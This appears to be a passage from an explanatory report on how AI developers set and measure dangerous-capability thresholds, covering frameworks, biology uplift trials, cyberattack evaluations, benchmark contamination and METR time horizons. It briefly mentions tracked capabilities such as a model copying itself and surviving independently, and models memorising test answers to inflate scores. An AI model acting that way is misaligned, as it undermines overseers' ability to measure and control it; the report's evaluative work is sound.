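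A model at a tracked level could already contribute to some harm, whereas a model at an alert threshold may only be close enough to the critical level to cause concern. Google has tracked levels for weapons and misalignment but not for cyberattacks, so the alert threshold is its only formal warning below the critical level for cyberattacks.

The framework gives no formula for placing an alert threshold, but one can be estimated from the rate of progress and the time between assessments. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80, scores are rising by 5 points a month, and the next full assessment is four months away. Scores could rise by 20 points before then, so the alert has to be at 60 or lower. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, a model that scores 59 today would not set off the alert but could pass 80 in just over two months, before the next assessment. In practice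 nobody knows exactly which score is dangerous, so the gap between the alert and the danger level is partly a guess.

Google first gives updated versions of a model a lighter check, based on general benchmarks and on facts such as the model's size. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier argument that the risk was acceptable. The lighter check could miss a dangerous skill that general benchmarks do not detect. Google may also run short versions of the early warning evaluations at this stage, which would catch some of those cases.

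### Why Anthropic gave up its numbers

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a fixed safety buffer by calling for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from a dangerous level. Anthropic dropped this figure in October 2024 because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, according to its public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new risks or give warning too early. Instead, staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

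Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, relies even more on judgement. A model crosses its first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses another if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

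Flexible thresholds let developers adapt their assessments as AI changes. Google Flu Trends kept the same formula for almost four years while its errors grew, and a fixed test of AI could go out of date faster than that. But outsiders cannot easily check a developer's judgement, and the people who make it are employed by the company that wants to release the model. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

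OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to using a numerical trigger. It has two levels for each danger: High, where a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, where it could open up new ones. OpenAI sets "indicator" scores for its automated tests in advance. When a model reaches one, staff may investigate further, for example by asking specialists to try to get the model to show the dangerous skill. People still decide whether the model has reached High or Critical.

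Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can take weeks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), preliminary evidence emerged on 7 August 2026 that a model called Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattack. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

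The table compares the three companies' frameworks.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |
| Timing | Before a new frontier model's first external release, then after major improvements | A risk report every three to six months, plus separate analyses of much more capable models | Before each frontier release |
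| Who decides | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| Trigger | Judgement, after an alert threshold | Judgement, with some numbers for automated research | Judgement, after a preset test score |

Assessments before release can miss dangers that arise while a model is still inside the company. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

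In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept or specify a capability threshold at which they would pause development.

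The scores are based on written policies, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. They also predate the current versions of Google's and Anthropic's policies, although neither sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

### Key risk indicators

Risk managers in other industries often use *key risk indicators*, measurements that stand in for the level of a risk, each with a limit that triggers action. An AI developer could pair each key risk indicator with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. The developer would set limits for both based on how much risk it is willing to accept.

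Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. Experts estimate that this chance would be 2% for a model that scores above 60% on a test of laboratory problem-solving and has no safeguards. The test score is the key risk indicator, and its limit is 60%. Above that limit, safeguards have to cut the risk by a factor of 20, so the developer requires them to block at least 95% of dangerous requests in testing. The percentage of requests blocked is the key control indicator.

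Outsiders could check both numbers, but they cannot check a general judgement that a model is safe. However, the 2% is an expert guess about an event with almost no past cases. If the true figure were 10%, the same safeguards would leave a risk of 0.5%, five times the limit, and neither indicator would reveal the mistake. The calculation also assumes that blocking 95% of test requests stops 95% of the danger, which may be wrong if the most capable attackers are also the best at getting past safeguards.

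### Breaking a danger into earlier steps

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes triggers that come earlier than most current thresholds. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines a precursory capability as a skill a model must have to carry out a dangerous action. Developers would order these skills from the most basic to those closest to catastrophe and assign a response to each.

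The steps toward a cyberattack that needs no human help might be understanding unfamiliar code, finding a flaw in it, turning the flaw into a working attack, and finally carrying out the whole operation. A company could respond to the early steps by testing more often, and restrict release only at the later ones.

If a dangerous task requires a particular skill, every model that can do the task has that skill, so a reliable test for the skill would have very high sensitivity. Its positive predictive value could be low, because many models that can find software flaws could not carry out an attack alone. These false alarms are tolerable when responses to the early steps require few resources.

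The approach would fail if a model could reach the same goal another way, such as by tricking an employee into revealing a password instead of finding a flaw. It would also give little warning if one new model gained several of the skills at once.

Apollo wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as they find it, before releasing the model. It also wants the institutes to alert one another. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start by seeking developers' agreement on a common list of precursors.

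Anthropic did something similar in 2024, when it turned one of its thresholds, a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently, into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. It had concluded that this ability, at the level it first chose, did not justify those safeguards. Its current policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research.

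### Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

All three companies treat automated AI research as a danger in itself because it could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone could prepare for them. It is also the danger they can observe most directly. Google's testers have to allow for outsiders who try much harder than they do to get dangerous help from a model. But Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence.

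AI reaches one of Google's critical levels for research when it has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts either of two signs as Critical. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so a company that waited for the lagging indicator would get its warning very late.

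Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the company sees or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and algorithms together normally deliver a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

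In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, progress might have fallen to a threefold gain a year without the tools but stayed at ninefold with them. This would not count, even though the tools have doubled the rate, since two years at threefold would also give ninefold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue steadily rather than accelerate. That may be right, but if the cause of the slowdown then eased, progress could speed up suddenly after a long period with no warning in the overall rate.

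In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to a September post of the same title, OpenAI estimated how often AI agents completed the research tasks they were given without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

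Those differences matter because research depends on many steps. If a project needed one task of each kind, and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both unaided about 20% of the time (79% × 25%). OpenAI cautioned in September that bottlenecks would probably make overall progress rise more slowly than its measures of agent use.

Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. The rate may stay flat while agents get much better if people give them harder work, or rise without any improvement in the agents if people learn to delegate only what agents do well. Changes in search habits distorted Google's flu estimates in a similar way. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could shift the rate in either direction. Grouping tasks by how long a person would need to do them reduces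 the problem of changing difficulty but does not remove it.

Google's threshold for faster AI progress requires a different kind of measure, such as an internal index of how capable successive models are. If the index had risen by 10 points a year for several years and then rose by 20 in a year, that would suggest the pace of progress had doubled, provided each point represented the same gain in capability throughout.

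Such an index matches what the thresholds describe more closely than OpenAI's task figures do, because it measures the results of research. But it changes only after the research has produced a better model, and it cannot separate AI's contribution from that of extra computing power. OpenAI's figures could give an earlier warning, but nobody has established how high they would have to go before overall progress accelerated. A sharp rise in both would be much stronger evidence of acceleration than a rise in either alone, especially if computing power had grown no faster than usual.

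Statements by company leaders are harder to interpret than either measure. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). That alone does not show that Google's models have reached the company's critical level, because AI's contribution could be major and still only offset a slowdown elsewhere.

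Independent reviewers can examine such claims only if a company shows them its data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. Much of it was open to several interpretations, which readers cannot weigh without seeing it.

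### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to define tiers of risk by what a model can do and to keep monitoring models after release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

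These laws contain numerical thresholds, such as California's 10²⁶ computing operations in training, but those determine which models the rules cover. Developers still choose what level of capability to treat as dangerous.

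## Do tests of dangerous capabilities predict real danger?

In biology, written tests have so far predicted danger poorly. In 2025 an AI model outscored most virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. But in the largest laboratory trial to date, beginners with access to such models finished the work no more often than beginners with only the internet. A trial like this is the closest available measure of real danger, but this one was too small to be conclusive, and developers have since released much stronger models.

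### The virology benchmark

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. Each question lists statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not get help from AI or colleagues. They got about 22% right. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

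Developers can run a test like this on every new model before release. But experts wrote the questions, in technical language, and the test doesn't measure the abilities a beginner in a laboratory needs: noticing that something has gone wrong, describing it to the model, telling good advice from bad and carrying out the good advice by hand.

In 2024, OpenAI ran an early study of how people perform with a model's help, as a step towards an early-warning system. It asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to plan parts of a biological attack on paper, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but both differences could have been due to chance. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long out of date and the participants did no laboratory work.

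### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Active Site, a research non-profit. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked in a fully equipped laboratory but received no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

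The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues estimate that the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is held at 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 1.6% to 17% for the AI group. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

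The results for single tasks lean slightly towards AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

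None of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding against 62.5% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. With this many comparisons, though, one or two favourable results could be due to chance.

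People with AI also got further through the tasks they did not finish, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps in each task follow one another and a person who starts well counts towards several of them.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The trial therefore suggests that AI had a modest benefit, or possibly none.

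The participants' opinions fit that reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report their median forecasts, from which the ratios below follow:

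| | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists predicted the completion rates least accurately, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than the superforecasters did, which was closer to the result. Neither comparison is firm, because there were only 17 virologists.

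The trial is strong evidence against the predicted completion rates. If the superforecasters' 16% had been right, about 12 people in the AI group would have finished, and a result as low as four would have been very unlikely. The trial is much weaker evidence against the predicted ratios, because a doubling lies inside the confidence interval.

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people thought a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered both before and after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The researchers then asked them to imagine a later trial. Their median estimate was 1.3% if half of the trial's participants succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did. A tenfold rise in laboratory success raised the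 estimated risk about fourfold, which suggests that the respondents saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from AI for beginners working only on computers. The 57 participants worked on difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, with and without AI in turn. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single coding task with or without AI.

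AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or to roughly three and a half times its original level. The headline claim that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate uses a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%.

Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so older or weaker models cannot explain the contrast with the laboratory trial. Four of the 77 people in the trial's AI group finished the laboratory tasks. About 17 would have finished if AI had raised the odds of finishing by a factor of 4.16.

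The two results are compatible because participants did different tasks in each study. A beginner can score well on a written question by copying the model's answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, the beginner has to turn the answer into a long series of actions, and one serious mistake can ruin the work even if the earlier advice was good. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners missed some of the models' help even on written questions.

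The resources available to the comparison group also matter. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, everyone received the scientific paper that contained the key method, and the AI group did no better than the others (53.4% against 58.2%). The comparison is imperfect because part of the instructions was missing and some models refused to help. But the result is consistent with the laboratory trial, in which people without AI could still watch demonstrations on YouTube.

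*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A written benchmark can therefore be a good proxy for how well people with AI will answer similar questions but a poor proxy for what they can physically make.

### How much reassurance does the trial offer?

Since the trial, several researchers have questioned whether a lack of hands-on skill was what held the participants back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before any manual work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

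Of the 60 people who requested materials, only 29 made choices in their final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis made manual skill look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, although many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

The models had often given wrong advice at this stage. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is a good reason to expect a larger benefit in a new trial, although better advice does not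 guarantee better lab results.

Manual skill may also be easier to acquire than many people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques within weeks without supervision, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher.

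Another objection is that beginners are the wrong people to study. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, but people with some university training need less help to become dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that they may also gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and spot more of a model's errors.

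Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included a written trial on virology protocols, with PhD-level biologists as participants. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the assessment, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, although the model on its own scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. The model's very high benchmark score did not mean that even trained people could use it to produce a complete plan, let alone a successful experiment.

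Some features of the laboratory trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had free use of equipment and materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only 156 hours and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could spend months. It is unclear which set of differences matters more.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners wrote plans with either Beam or a competitor's model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, it measured how much more Beam would help than a model people could already use, rather than how much AI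 helps beyond the internet alone. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

Some newer tests come closer to real experiments. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a program that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA successfully. Robots remove some of the need for manual skill, so the laboratory trial may become a worse guide as automation spreads. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The answers came from actual experiments and could not have been in its training data. However, the test only measured how well the model predicts results, which is far from being able to produce them.

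### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026 Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model is low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either.

Like Apollo's precursory capabilities, knowledge of virology is something a dangerous model needs but many harmless models also have. A low score was therefore good evidence that a model was safe, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Once nearly every new model passes the quick tests, evaluators also can't use them to tell which models are more dangerous.

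Longer trials could reduce the ambiguity, but stronger models are available by the time they end. Active Site's participants started work in June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. METR, citing one of the trial's senior authors, reports that four new frontier models were launched while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, between METR's figures for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Time and skilled staff were the bigger obstacles, since four people had to work on it for more than a year.

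An eight-month-old trial result is a much poorer guide to the latest AI models than two-week-old figures are to current flu levels. Google also had more than a thousand data points to calibrate its first flu model, while a trial like this gives only one. Nobody can tell from one result how much a ten-point gain on a virology benchmark would improve a beginner's success in the laboratory.

Developers therefore have to rely on judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, but judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The Active Site result does not support that second judgement, but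 it does not contradict it either, because the participants used models from a year earlier. No published laboratory trial has tested the claim directly.

### Faster answers about cyberattack

Researchers can find out much sooner whether a model can hack real software. When a model reports a flaw in a program, they can try the attack on a private copy and often see within hours whether it works. The program's developers can then confirm the flaw and fix it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on real software, including version 147 of the Firefox browser. OpenAI's September conclusion about Astra's hacking skills also concerned real systems, so it was much more direct evidence of danger than a score on written questions.

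Previously unknown flaws are especially good evidence because the model cannot have memorised them. Researchers can also use them to check the benchmarks. In Anthropic's tests of skills such as turning a flaw into a working attack, Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview. If those scores are a good proxy, then with the same software and computing budget Mythos 5 should find and exploit many more new flaws than Opus 4.8, and slightly more than Mythos Preview. This comparison might take days or weeks, and researchers could repeat it for every new model.

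The evidence is still incomplete. If a model reports 200 flaws in a browser and the developers confirm 150, the positive predictive value is 75%, but nobody can calculate the sensitivity without knowing how many flaws the browser contains. Researchers could use an old version whose flaws have since been found, but the model may have read about them in training.

A confirmed flaw also shows only what a model can do. To cause harm, an attacker has to find an organisation that still runs the faulty software, get past its other defences and go unnoticed long enough to do damage. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The number of confirmed flaws could therefore rise sharply while the number of break-ins falls.

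## Why do measures of AI capability lose their meaning over time?

A test of AI capability loses its meaning when scores change for reasons unrelated to the ability, or stop changing while the ability keeps growing. Both have happened to leading tests of AI programming. Some causes made scores too high and others made them too low, so no simple correction could fix the scores.

### Leaked answers and faulty marking

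SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used from August 2024 to measure progress. Each problem comes from a bug reported in one of 12 public software projects. The model reads the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes its own fix. It succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model cannot see.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4%. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it did not specify.

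About 82 of the 500 problems are therefore unfair. A model using only the information in the descriptions would probably not score much above 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was already near that limit.

Faulty tests of this kind make scores too low, while *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data, makes them too high. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its identification number.

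The two faults also interact, because a model that has memorized the original repair can supply the unmentioned function name and pass a test that would reject an equally good repair from another model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the whole six-month rise, although OpenAI does not estimate how much of the rise came from contamination.

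OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. If so, sound problems can supply at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken ones. One likely reason models can pass broken problems is that some tests check too little and accept an incomplete repair, which reviewers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems.

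### When scores reach the ceiling

*Saturation* occurs when models answer nearly everything on a test correctly, so the score can hardly rise. If the first model scores 80% and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before, the next three score 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 2.5, although mistakes fall by the same proportion each time.

If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97%, and an alert set at 98% will never go off. A saturated test therefore understates progress, as do the quick biology tests that nearly every new model passes.

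Evaluators can write a harder test, but its percentage scores can't be compared with those from the old one. METR tried to avoid this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, a unit that keeps its meaning as tasks get harder.

### How METR turns task length into one number

METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. The version METR introduced in January 2026 works as follows:

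1. METR collects 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A computer can check the results automatically.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody attempts a task or nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates its length.
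3. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR records the share of attempts that succeed.
4. METR fits a curve relating success to task length. Tasks in a group of similar ones count for less, so that a large group does not dominate the result.

The curve, which METR (2026) explains in an analysis of its own method, is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

- P is the probability that the model completes the task.
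- t is the time a person needs for it.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, is close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With these values, the curve gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours, so a model with a 12-hour horizon is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

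The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also compares the human testers to new employees or freelancers, because they start without background on the task. A 12-hour horizon therefore probably corresponds to less than 12 hours of work for an employee who already knows the project.

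### A five-hour horizon becomes a working week

In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. Within weeks, it estimated Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was more than twice the length of the longest task in the set. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy" in a post quoted by Understanding AI.

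METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of the hard tasks. Otherwise METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve beyond the data, and the curve's shape depends on the easier tasks. The table shows how METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 changes with reasonable choices in the analysis.

| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
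| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row is strange because crediting the model with extra successes lowers its score. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the failures, the curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

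Errors in estimating how long tasks take people also matter most for the strongest models. When METR doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more, to 31, people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. About one in five of the researchers' estimates is probably wrong by more than a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose length was overestimated, which inflates the time horizon of any model that solves them. METR thinks correcting for this would lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

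Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. This suggests that the headline 50% figure was probably too high near the top of its range, and that the less well-known 80% figure, which requires greater reliability, was too low. In March METR also corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is known more reliably than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, much as correlation hid the errors of scale in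 Google Flu Trends.

An alarm depends on the level of the measured horizon. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of growth, so an alarm set at a 40-hour horizon could go off about five months too early or too late.

Equal multiples may not mean equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on the same 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though the standard chart gives both jumps the same height.

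METR released its enlarged set of tasks at the end of January and was already describing it as nearly saturated in its February progress report (METR, 2026). In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks, including a competition to speed up the training of a small language model. A few hard tasks can still challenge a strong model, but the results depend heavily on which tasks the evaluators choose.

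On 20 November METR published a new version of the chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

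This is fast even by the standards of people who follow the measure closely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### Better tools for the same model

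A test result also depends on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators can do this in several ways, such as by writing better prompts, allowing more computing time or improving the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work step by step.

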